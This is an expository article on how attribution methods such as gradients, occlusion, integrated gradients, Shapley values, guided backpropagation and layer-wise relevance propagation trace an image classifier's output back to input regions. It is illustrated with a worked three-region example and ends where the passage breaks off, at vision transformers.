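# Tracing neural network outputs to regions of the input when the mapping cannot be inverted

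## What it means to trace an output back to regions of the input

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture as a list of pixel values and computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Users often want to know which part of the picture a score came from. For example, a doctor who receives a computed severity grade for a photograph of a retina would like to see the lesions that led to the grade. Techniques for this are called attribution. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes attribution as assigning credit or blame to the features of the input, and for pictures it lists patches or "superpixels" (clusters of similar neighbouring pixels) as units a human reader can understand.

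A classifier cannot be run backward to recover its input because it is a many-to-one mapping, a function that gives the same output for different inputs and so has no inverse. The network that Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) examined in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* reduces a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, about 155,000 numbers, to 1,000 class scores, so a great many images must have the same scores. The set of all inputs that produce a given output is the preimage of that output.

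Inversion means finding members of the preimage. Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise and adjust an image $x$ until its code $\Phi(x)$, the numbers the network computes from it, comes close to a given code $\Phi_0$. They minimise $\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2+\lambda R(x)$, where $R$ penalises images that look unnatural, and they get several different pictures from one code. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, train a second network to reconstruct the image, and recover colours and rough contours from the predicted class probabilities alone.

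But a colour that can be recovered from the output did not necessarily raise the score. Mahendran and Vedaldi themselves distinguish the information an output preserves from how the output came about. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) likewise separates methods that reconstruct an input from methods that modify an input and measure the change. In attribution, the input is already known, and the task is to find which of its parts mattered for the output and by how much.

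### A picture with three regions

Tracing an output back to the input requires a target, which is the part of the output, or the feature inside the network, that one wants to explain, reduced to one number. Different targets can depend on different regions of the same image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) shows a photograph of people with a dog in which the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responds to the faces, while the class probability depends on the dog. The score for a class can also mean either its raw score or its probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images typical of a class by maximising the raw score, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

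A region is a group of input elements that the analyst treats as one unit, such as a patch of an image. A baseline is the reference input, or fill value, that represents the absence of a region's information. For images, black is a common baseline.

Take a picture with only three regions, each of uniform brightness, and a network that computes

$$f(r_1,r_2,r_3)=\max(0,\ r_1+2r_2-r_3).$$

The "max with zero" is the rectifier, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. At brightness (3, 1, 1) the output is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The pictures (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) also give 4, so we can't recover the input from the output alone. But if we know that the input was (3, 1, 1), we can still ask which region produced the 4.

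### Saliency: the effect of a small change

Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the gradient of the class score, that is, by how fast the score changes when that pixel alone changes a little:

$$w_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\ \text{ at the given input } x.$$

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the output score with respect to the pixels. A single backward pass, which is also used in training, computes all of these weights at once. For colour images, the paper keeps the largest absolute value among the colour channels at each pixel. The result is a saliency map, an image of attribution scores that can be laid over the input. The paper interprets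 high values as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most.

In the three-region picture the gradient is (1, 2, −1), so region 2 ranks first. Brightening it by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, twice the effect of the same change in region 1. Taking absolute values would turn the scores into (1, 2, 1) and hide that brightening region 3 lowers the output. For this reason, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues left absolute-value maps out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

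Gradients don't reflect an input's contribution where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x, the only input, from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Decomposition: sharing out the score

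A decomposition is an attribution whose scores should add up to the target, or to its change from a baseline. The most literal way to look for such scores is to take a region away and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at every position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the face hidden and a ball still visible the top label became "tennis ball". This is occlusion:

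$$O_i=f(x)-f(x_{[i\leftarrow b]}),$$

where $x_{[i\leftarrow b]}$ is the input with the fill value $b$ in place of region $i$. Ancona and colleagues repeated the procedure with squares of different sizes, and only the larger ones brought out the main subject. The choice of regions is therefore part of the result.

With black as the fill, the occlusion scores for our picture are 4 − 1 = 3 for region 1, 4 − 2 = 2 for region 2 and 4 − 5 = −1 for region 3. These happen to add up to the original output of 4, but occlusion scores don't always add up to the output. For example, min(x₁, x₂) is 1 at (1, 3). Setting either variable to zero reduces the output to zero, so each variable gets a score of 1, for a total of 2.

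Methods with the property of completeness rule this out. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the target's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan built integrated gradients to have it:

$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplies the average for each input element by the change in that element. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. On the function with the flat stretch, the first half of the path from 0 to 2 is on the slope, so the average gradient is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the change in output. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum of the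 attributions within 5% of the difference between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$.

In the three-region picture, with black as the baseline, every point on the path has the form (3α, α, α). The sum inside the rectifier is 4α, which is positive, so the gradient is (1, 2, −1) along the whole path. The integrated gradients are (3, 2, −1). Region 1 now ranks first because its three units of brightness contribute 1 each, while region 2's single unit contributes 2.

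These scores depend on the baseline. With a uniform grey picture (1, 1, 1) in place of black, the baseline output is 2, the difference to explain is 2, and the integrated gradients are (2, 0, 0). Region 2 scores zero because it has the same brightness as the baseline. For the same reason, black pixels always score zero with a black baseline, however heavily the network relies on them. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero and which carries no signal of its own. For object recognition they recommend the black image, but they grant that an image of pure noise would also qualify, so their advice narrows the choice without determining a single baseline.

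The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a joint cost among the people who caused it, is complete as well. Put the regions into the picture one at a time, in random order, and give each its average contribution on arrival. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write the version with a baseline, for a set $N$ of regions, as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],\qquad v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S}).$$

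Here $v(S)$ is the output when the regions in $S$ keep their real values and the rest take their baseline values. For our picture, the attributions are (17/6, 11/6, −2/3), or about (2.83, 1.83, −0.67). These also add up to 4, but they differ from the integrated gradients attributions because the rectifier prevents the output from falling below zero. When region 3 is added first, it therefore contributes nothing, and the region added next contributes one unit less than it otherwise would.

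Two complete methods can divide the same output differently. On min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, the variable that sets the minimum, while the Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them "somewhat subjective". Axioms don't settle the choice, because Sundararajan and Najmi prove, up to technical conditions, that each method is the only one to satisfy its own list of axioms, and the lists differ in a single item. For integrated gradients that item is proportionality, which requires shares to be proportional to the inputs if the function depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For the Shapley value it is monotonicity, which requires that raising an input not lower its share if raising it never lowers the function. Their example is (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated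 gradients assign 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value assigns them 170 and 46.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation to calculate. Three regions need eight evaluations, one for each subset, but for an image of 100 by 100 pixels a single ordering of the pixels takes 10,000, which is a practical reason to work with regions. Some versions don't use a baseline and instead average the model's output over training examples that match the features still present. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on a linear model of diabetes progression that uses only three of ten measurements. The seven unused measurements received non-zero scores, whereas the version with a baseline gave them zero.

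Whatever the baseline, a single score per region cannot fully describe how regions affect the output together. Integrated gradients give regions 1 and 2 a combined score of 3 + 2 = 5, but blacking out both lowers the output by only 4, because the rectifier stops it at zero. This is an interaction, a joint effect of several regions that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for occlusion and the four gradient-based methods they study, the scores in every subset of regions add up to the effect of removing that subset only if the model behaves linearly.

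### Selection: finding regions that preserve or destroy the target

Shares may not help someone who wants to know which parts of the input the network needed. A region is sufficient if it preserves the target when the baseline replaces everything else, and necessary if replacing it with the baseline destroys the target. Both definitions require a threshold for what counts as preserving or destroying the target.

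Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for the smallest sufficient region directly. A mask $m$ marks the pixels to keep, and blur replaces the others. For each area $a$ they look for the mask that keeps the target highest, and then take the smallest area that reaches a threshold $f_0$:

$$m_a=\arg\max_{\text{area}(m)=a} f(m\otimes x),\qquad a^*=\min\{a:\ f(m_a\otimes x)\ge f_0\}.$$

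A "deletion" version looks instead for the mask whose removal lowers the target most.

With three regions, one can try every set. With the rest of the picture black, region 1 alone gives 3, region 2 gives 2 and region 3 gives 0. Regions 1 and 3 together give 2, regions 2 and 3 give 1, and regions 1 and 2 give 5. The smallest set that keeps the output at 4 or more is therefore regions 1 and 2, which score higher than the whole picture because the suppressing region is gone. The same thing happens in real images. Fong and colleagues found that keeping about 15% of the area of a porcupine photograph gave a higher score than the full image. The answer depends on the threshold as well as the baseline. If an output of 3 is enough, region 1 suffices alone. When several regions can replace one another, there may be more than one smallest set.

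| What one wants to know about the picture (3, 1, 1) | Method | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output respond to slight brightening? | Gradient | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| How far does the output fall if the region goes black? | Occlusion | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| How does the 4 divide up, along a straight path from black? | Integrated gradients | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| How does the 4 divide up, averaged over orders of arrival? | Shapley value | 17/6 | 11/6 | −2/3 |
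| Which regions are enough for an output of 4? | Selection | keep | keep | drop |

All of these rows are correct. We know the function completely, so the disagreement cannot come from a poor approximation. The rows differ because they measure different things. Brightening one region slightly raises the score most if that region is region 2, but region 1 contributes the most to the existing score of 4. Cropping the picture without lowering the score requires keeping both regions.

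Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attribution, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each input, from global attribution, which measures how much each input contributes to the output. In their example, capital in ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. An extra dollar would return nearly ten times as much in the second investment, although the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) classifies methods the same way, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that local methods should be compared only with local ones, and global with global. Many disputes over which saliency map is "right" seem to come from comparing a local method with a global one.

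### Deletion and insertion curves

Anyone can check a formula with three regions by hand, but a real network requires a test of faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution matches what the model does when its input changes. Researchers used to check whether the highest scores fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, in which case a map would score lower for correctly highlighting the road.

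"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" proposes two curves for evaluating how well an attribution method ranks pixels. The deletion curve plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels set to zero, in batches from the highest attribution to the lowest. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. The RISE method averages random masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. On the ResNet50 classifier, it had a deletion score of 0.108, against 0.142 for a sliding occlusion window, and an insertion score of 0.727, against 0.662.

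In the three-region picture, deleting regions in the order given by integrated gradients (1, 2, 3) takes the output through 4, 1, 0, 0, with an area of 1. The gradient's order (2, 1, 3) gives 4, 2, 0, 0 and an area of 4/3. Deletion therefore favours integrated gradients, and so does insertion from black, by 10/3 to 3. But both tests measure the effect of removal, so methods designed for removal score better on them. The gradient perfectly predicts the effect of a slight change, so its worse scores don't mean that it is less faithful.

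Even among such methods, which one does better can depend on the point along the curve at which they are compared. On an image of a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues found that the pixels ranked highest by occlusion had the larger effect at first, but that integrated gradients overtook occlusion after about 20 pixels. Occlusion scores each pixel in isolation, so it misses groups that matter only together. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, which would explain why RISE does especially well on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and tests the network near it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary picture far away.

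The fill also causes problems. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may classify an oval patch of image on a plain canvas as a balloon, so they blur the canvas for insertion. Blurring raises every method's insertion score. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. Both choices are reasonable, but they make the two scores depend partly on how the network handles blur and flat patches.

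The underlying problem affects occlusion, Shapley values and selection as much as the curves. A photograph with a black rectangle in it may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the score may then drop only because the network was not trained on such images, and that no empirical test they could think of separates this effect from a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. They do not measure how large the effect is. Integrated gradients with a black baseline avoid the rectangles because the images along the path are dimmed copies of the original, while Shapley values require mixtures of real and black pixels.

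In the three-region picture, suppose that regions 2 and 3 were equally bright in every training image. Then max(0, r₁ + r₂) would have fitted the training data exactly as well as our function, and it also gives 4 at (3, 1, 1). If we black out region 2, our function gives 2 and the alternative gives 3. The training data do not determine which value is right, so the occlusion score for region 2 depends on which function the network happened to learn. Using smaller changes does not avoid the problem, because changing region 2 alone, however slightly, produces a kind of picture that the training set did not contain. The gradient is (1, 2, −1) for our function and (1, 1, 0) for the alternative.

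## Running an image classifier backward through layers that lose information

A convolutional network computes its class scores in layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over its input and records how well each patch matches each filter, which gives one "feature map" per filter. Two operations that follow the filters discard information. The rectifier replaces negative numbers with zero, so −3 and −7 both become 0. Max-pooling divides a feature map into small blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. A block containing 1, 5, 2 and 3 becomes 5, and later layers receive neither the other three numbers nor the position of the 5.

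Several methods still run the network backward from the output to the pixels. Some try to reconstruct the part of the image that activated a feature, while others pass the output score back through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer.

### Recording the position of each maximum

Max-pooling becomes partly reversible if one writes down, during the forward pass, where each maximum was. Zeiler and Fergus built their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, on this idea. Their target was a single activation, meaning the value of one feature at one position in some layer. They ran an image through a trained classifier, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and sent the remaining one back toward the pixels by repeating these steps:

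1. Unpooling puts each value back at the recorded position, which they call a switch, and fills the rest of the block with zeros. In the example above, the 5 returns to its own corner while the 1, 2 and 3 come back as zeros.
2. Rectification sets negative values to zero. Feature maps in the forward pass never contain negative numbers after the rectifier, so Zeiler and Fergus require the same of the reconstruction.
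3. Filtering applies the network's own filters in transposed form. Each value spreads over the patch it came from, in proportion to the filter's weights.

In a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs, second-layer features responded to corners and colour edges, fourth-layer features to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer features to entire objects. The reconstructions showed that one fifth-layer feature was responding to grass in the background of the patches that activated it most, which otherwise seemed to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus also checked the reconstructions by occlusion. When they covered the region that a reconstruction showed, activity in the corresponding feature map dropped sharply.

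Much of the detail in these pictures comes from the switches rather than the activation being traced. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared reconstructions from networks with different kinds of pooling. With max-pooling, the reconstruction recovered many of the image's edges. With average pooling, which has no maximum position to record as a switch, it had no discernible structure. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, trained a classifier without pooling layers and found that the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers. They attribute this to higher-layer features responding to many different patterns, so that no single image corresponds to a feature and a reconstruction needs extra information about the particular image.

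A more recent experiment, in *Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024), indicates how much this extra information contains. For each test image, they recorded which units the rectifiers switched off and which positions won the pooling. They then gave the network an empty image and applied the recorded pattern in place of the rectifiers and pooling. VGG16 still chose the correct class out of 1,000 for 57.5% of the images, compared with 69.8% when it received the images themselves. For ResNet50, the figures were 56.9% and 74.4%. A backward method that uses this pattern can therefore produce a detailed picture of the input even if the output it starts from contributes almost nothing.

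### Three ways back through a rectifier

Springenberg and colleagues wanted a method that would work without switches. They noticed that the deconvnet and the plain gradient differ mainly in how they treat rectifiers, and they combined the two treatments into guided backpropagation. Let $y$ be the number that enters a rectifier on the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that arrives at the same rectifier from above on the way back. The signal $T$ that continues downward is

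$$T_{\text{gradient}}=R\,[y>0],\qquad T_{\text{deconvnet}}=R\,[R>0],\qquad T_{\text{guided}}=R\,[y>0]\,[R>0],$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four units cover all the cases:

| Forward input $y$ | Signal from above $R$ | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

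The gradient blocks signals at units that were off, because a slight change to their input would not affect anything above them. The deconvnet ignores whether a unit was on and blocks negative signals, which come from units that lower the target. Guided backpropagation blocks both kinds of signal, and it produced much sharper pictures than the other two methods, with or without switches. But neither it nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues point out, so it isn't obvious what their scores mean.

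The deconvnet and guided backpropagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. In the three-region picture, the function max(0, r₁ + 2r₂ − r₃) has a single rectifier, and all three rules give (1, 2, −1) at (3, 1, 1). Now suppose that the network first sends each brightness through a separate rectifier. Brightness is never negative, so the output is the same for every possible picture, and the gradient is still (1, 2, −1). But the deconvnet and guided backpropagation block the signal of −1 at region 3's rectifier and give (1, 2, 0), so region 3 no longer appears to suppress the output.

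### Passing the score down: layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, doesn't try to reconstruct the input. It starts with the score itself and hands it down from layer to layer so that the total stays the same. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each of its inputs $i$ receives a share in proportion to what it contributed, which is its activation $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ij}$:

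$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k a_kw_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

In the three-region picture, the contributions of 3, 2 and −1 add up to 4, and the relevance to share out is also 4. The regions therefore get 3/4, 2/4 and −1/4 of it, or (3, 2, −1).

A popular variant counts only the positive contributions. These are 3 and 2, so regions 1 and 2 get 3/5 and 2/5 of the 4, and the result is (2.4, 1.6, 0). It also adds up to 4. Both variants belong to the same family as the αβ-rule, which shares out positive and negative contributions separately:

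$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{[a_iw_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k[a_kw_{kj}]^+}-\beta\,\frac{[a_iw_{ij}]^-}{\sum_k[a_kw_{kj}]^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1,$$

where $[u]^+=\max(0,u)$ and $[u]^-=\max(0,-u)$. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 gives (4.8, 3.2, −4), which again adds up to 4. In general the answer is (2.4α, 1.6α, −4β), so there are infinitely many ways to conserve the score. With α = 2, region 3 gets −4, although blacking it out would raise the output by only 1. Conservation therefore does not single out one answer, and a user who sees that the scores add up correctly has learned little about whether they are the right ones.

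Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to justify the choice of rule. For each unit, it looks for a root, which is an input at which the unit's value is zero. It then credits each part of the input with its weight times the difference between its value and its value at the root. If regions 1 and 2 lose four fifths of their brightness, the picture becomes (0.6, 0.2, 1), which is a root because 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0. The differences are 2.4, 0.8 and 0, and multiplying them by the weights gives the attribution (2.4, 1.6, 0), the same as under the positive-only rule. Other roots give different attributions. The nearest root, (7/3, −1/3, 5/3), gives (2/3, 8/3, 2/3), which credits region 3 with raising the output. Requiring brightness to be nonnegative rules out this root but leaves many others, so the result depends on the direction of the search.

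The basic rule has a simpler interpretation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that in a network made of linear layers, rectifiers and max-pooling it gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, show why such products add up to the output. Once an image has fixed which rectifiers are on, a network of this kind is a linear function of the pixels, and the gradient contains its weights. Most real networks also add a constant, or bias, at each unit, and then

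$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_l b_l\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_l}.$$

The pixels account only for the first sum, but the second can matter a great deal. If the empty image that Han and colleagues used consisted of zeros, the bias terms alone produced scores that classified more than half of the images correctly. Relevance assigned to the biases doesn't appear on the saliency map.

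### Replacing what the network has learned with random numbers

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. For a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the same holds for saliency maps of deep networks. In one version, they replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, until every layer was random. In another, they randomised a single layer and kept the rest. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so that the networks could not learn any real relation between the inputs and the classes. After each change, they compared the new map with the original using rank correlation, an index of structural similarity, and the correlation between histograms of the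 maps' edges.

The gradient maps changed a lot as the randomisation moved down through the network. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), guided backpropagation kept producing much the same map even after every layer was random. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) adds that Guided Grad-CAM also failed. This is not independent evidence, because Guided Grad-CAM combines guided backpropagation with a coarser map of regions.

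Passing the randomisation test doesn't show that a map is faithful, since a map of pure noise would also change with the weights. Failing it is more informative, but what a failure shows depends on which parts of the map stayed the same. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input still showed the outline of a handwritten 3 after randomisation, and that LRP maps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The digit's outline appears whatever the weights are because black background pixels always score zero, as they do in integrated gradients with a black baseline. The outline is therefore not evidence that the network attends to the digit, though the relative scores of the pixels inside it may still depend on the weights.

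### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain how a network that has learned nothing can still give a clear saliency map. They start with a small network that has one layer of random filters, a rectifier, and a final layer of random weights $V$ that computes the class scores. Consider one patch $y$ of the image. For this patch, guided backpropagation adds up the filters $w$ that matched it ($w^\top y>0$, so the unit was on) and whose weight $V$ is positive. A random filter points in any direction, but those that match the patch point, on average, the same way as the patch, because their components in all other directions cancel out:

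$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,[w^\top y>0]\,\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. With enough filters, the sum looks like the patch. All the patches together look like the image, and it makes no difference which class one asks about.

The plain gradient adds up the same filters but keeps both the positive and negative values of $V$. These average to zero, so the result is noise, which is a fair description of a random network. The deconvnet keeps only positive signals, whether or not a filter matched the patch, so the filters cancel and it also gives noise. With max-pooling, the deconvnet starts to redraw the image too, because the largest value in a block almost always comes from a filter that matched, and the switches select those filters.

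The larger the filters, the more of them are needed. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Far more units are needed when each is connected to the whole image. In their experiments, a random network with 70,000 such units redrew an image of 64 by 64 pixels less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters. So the clarity of the maps depends on the small filters that nearly all image classifiers have, trained or untrained.

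The mathematical argument is weaker for trained networks. It assumes that all units in the first fully connected layer receive nearly the same pattern of weights, and the evidence for this is a comparison of two randomly chosen units. The experiments are more convincing. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. In the trained VGG-16 network, the two gradient maps differed much more than the two maps from guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the other two stayed almost the same. Finally, when they kept the trained convolutional layers but randomised the fully connected layers that compute the classes, the guided backpropagation map looked as it did for the fully trained network.

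Training does affect these maps, because trained filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues therefore call the recovery in trained networks partial. The maps show roughly the set of patches that pass through the convolutional layers, and this set is nearly the same for every class.

The result is less damaging to Zeiler and Fergus's use of the deconvnet. A feature in a convolutional layer depends only on a limited patch of the image, so even a method that merely redraws this patch will put the feature in the right place, and their occlusion check confirmed the location. The result does cast doubt on conclusions about which structures inside the patch excited the feature. A class score depends on the entire image, so redrawing the input doesn't locate anything.

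### Why many rules lose the last layers

Adebayo and colleagues found a failure in guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues later found the same failure in a much larger group of methods, including LRP with the αβ-rule, deep Taylor decomposition and the deconvnet, and proved why it occurs for the positive-only rule.

Under that rule, passing relevance down through one layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries. Over many layers, the product of these matrices approaches, under mild conditions, a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Whatever relevance one starts with at the output, the map at the input is therefore nearly the same except for its overall scale, and normalising the map for display removes that difference.

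A network with two units per layer is enough to see this. Suppose that at every layer the first unit sends 80% of its relevance to the first unit below and 20% to the second, while the second unit sends 40% and 60%. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another class with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
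| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 5 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.66, 0.34) |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two maps to 40% of its previous size. After five layers the maps are almost identical, although the classes had nothing in common at the start. The total is still 1 in every row, so conserving the total doesn't preserve the difference. In a real network the percentages depend on the image and vary from layer to layer, but for a given image they are the same for every class.

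Sixt and colleagues tested a small network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images each. In VGG-16, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were practically indistinguishable. They also inserted random relevance values at a chosen layer, propagated them back toward the input, and measured how closely the results converged to a single direction. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, because each convolutional unit passes relevance only to its neighbourhood, but it was still considerable in ResNet-50.

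The interaction of positive and negative relevance keeps a rule from converging. The plain gradient doesn't converge, so neither do gradient times input, the basic LRP rule or integrated gradients. DeepLIFT, which passes down the difference between each unit's value and its value for a reference input, was the only modified rule in the study that didn't converge. Its positive relevance can become negative at a negative weight, and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. The αβ-rule has some negative relevance, but not enough to prevent convergence at α = 2, β = 1, and even α = 5 gave considerable convergence in ResNet-50. Larger values of α prevented convergence but produced noisy maps.

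The proof covers the positive-only rule and deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' analysis for guided backpropagation, where the mechanism is different. For PatternAttribution, a rule that estimates from data which part of a unit's input is signal, they have measurements and a partial argument but no proof.

A method that avoids convergence can still produce an unreadable or incorrect map. Gradient times input avoids it, but left the outline of the handwritten 3 in place. The two tests detect different faults, because a method that converges loses the relevance from the last layers on the way down, while the outline enters at the very end, when gradient times input multiplies by the pixels.

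### Learning to invert each layer

One reply to these findings is that the backward rules failed because people designed them by hand. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, train the backward pass instead. Beginning with the score of the chosen class, they fit a function for each layer that reconstructs the layer's activations $X_l$ as closely as possible from the signal $S_{l+1}$ that arrives from above:

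$$\min_{g_{l+1}}\ \|X_l-g_{l+1}(S_{l+1})\|^2,\qquad S_l=g_{l+1}(S_{l+1}).$$

For fully connected layers, the method fits the functions by ordinary linear regression. For convolutional layers, it trains new transposed filters, and for max-pooling layers, it keeps the deconvnet's switches. It then multiplies the weights of the fitted functions together to get the attribution.

The reconstruction was fed back into the network to test whether it preserves the information the network uses. The class scores differed from the original ones by an average of 10.1% for a simple network on handwritten digits, 16.5% for a convolutional network on the same task, and 21.1% for a convolutional network on small colour photographs. Counting only the cases in which the score fell, the averages were 2.6%, 2.3% and 10.6%. On larger photographs, 64.8% of the highest-scoring pixels for the VGG19 classifier lay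 inside a box around the object, against 51.8% for the best alternative method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The maps also differed clearly between classes. On a picture with a dog and a cat, the map for each class highlighted only the right animal.

These results show that a backward pass can be sensitive to the class and still look clean, but not that anyone has inverted a large classifier. On the larger photographs, Deng and colleagues mainly inverted the final part of the network, down to the top convolutional layer, where the image is represented as a 7 by 7 grid. They then enlarged this grid to the size of the photograph, so the backward pass skips the many layers below. Agreement with a box is also a weak test of faithfulness, as Petsiuk and colleagues objected. A better check would use images with planted evidence, where the responsible region is known.

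A more basic difficulty is that the method learns to predict activations from scores, which it can do whenever the two are correlated in the training data. If dogs usually appear on grass, the score for "dog" helps to reconstruct the grass even if the network never uses the grass. Deng and colleagues also found that reconstructions for different images of the same class were almost identical unless they switched off every unit that was off for the image in question. As with the deconvnet, the image-specific detail comes from the record of the forward pass.

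Other replies keep the network's own weights but change how the calculation uses them. For each image, Ruiz and colleagues learn a mask over the filters at every layer. The mask separates parts with a positive effect on the output, parts with a negative effect, and a remainder that should have no effect. Han and colleagues calculate relevance from the values before the rectifier, so units that were off also receive a share. They treat all features at each position as one vector and score an input by how far its contribution points in that vector's direction. With only one feature, this reduces to the basic LRP rule, and the three-region picture again gets (3, 2, −1).

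### Rules for transformers, and backward passes as games

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention to combine information across all of them. The attention weights, which set how much each patch contributes to another, depend on the image. Layer normalisation rescales the features of each patch using their own mean and variance. Both operations break the conservation that LRP relies on, because the factors that multiply the activations are no longer fixed weights.

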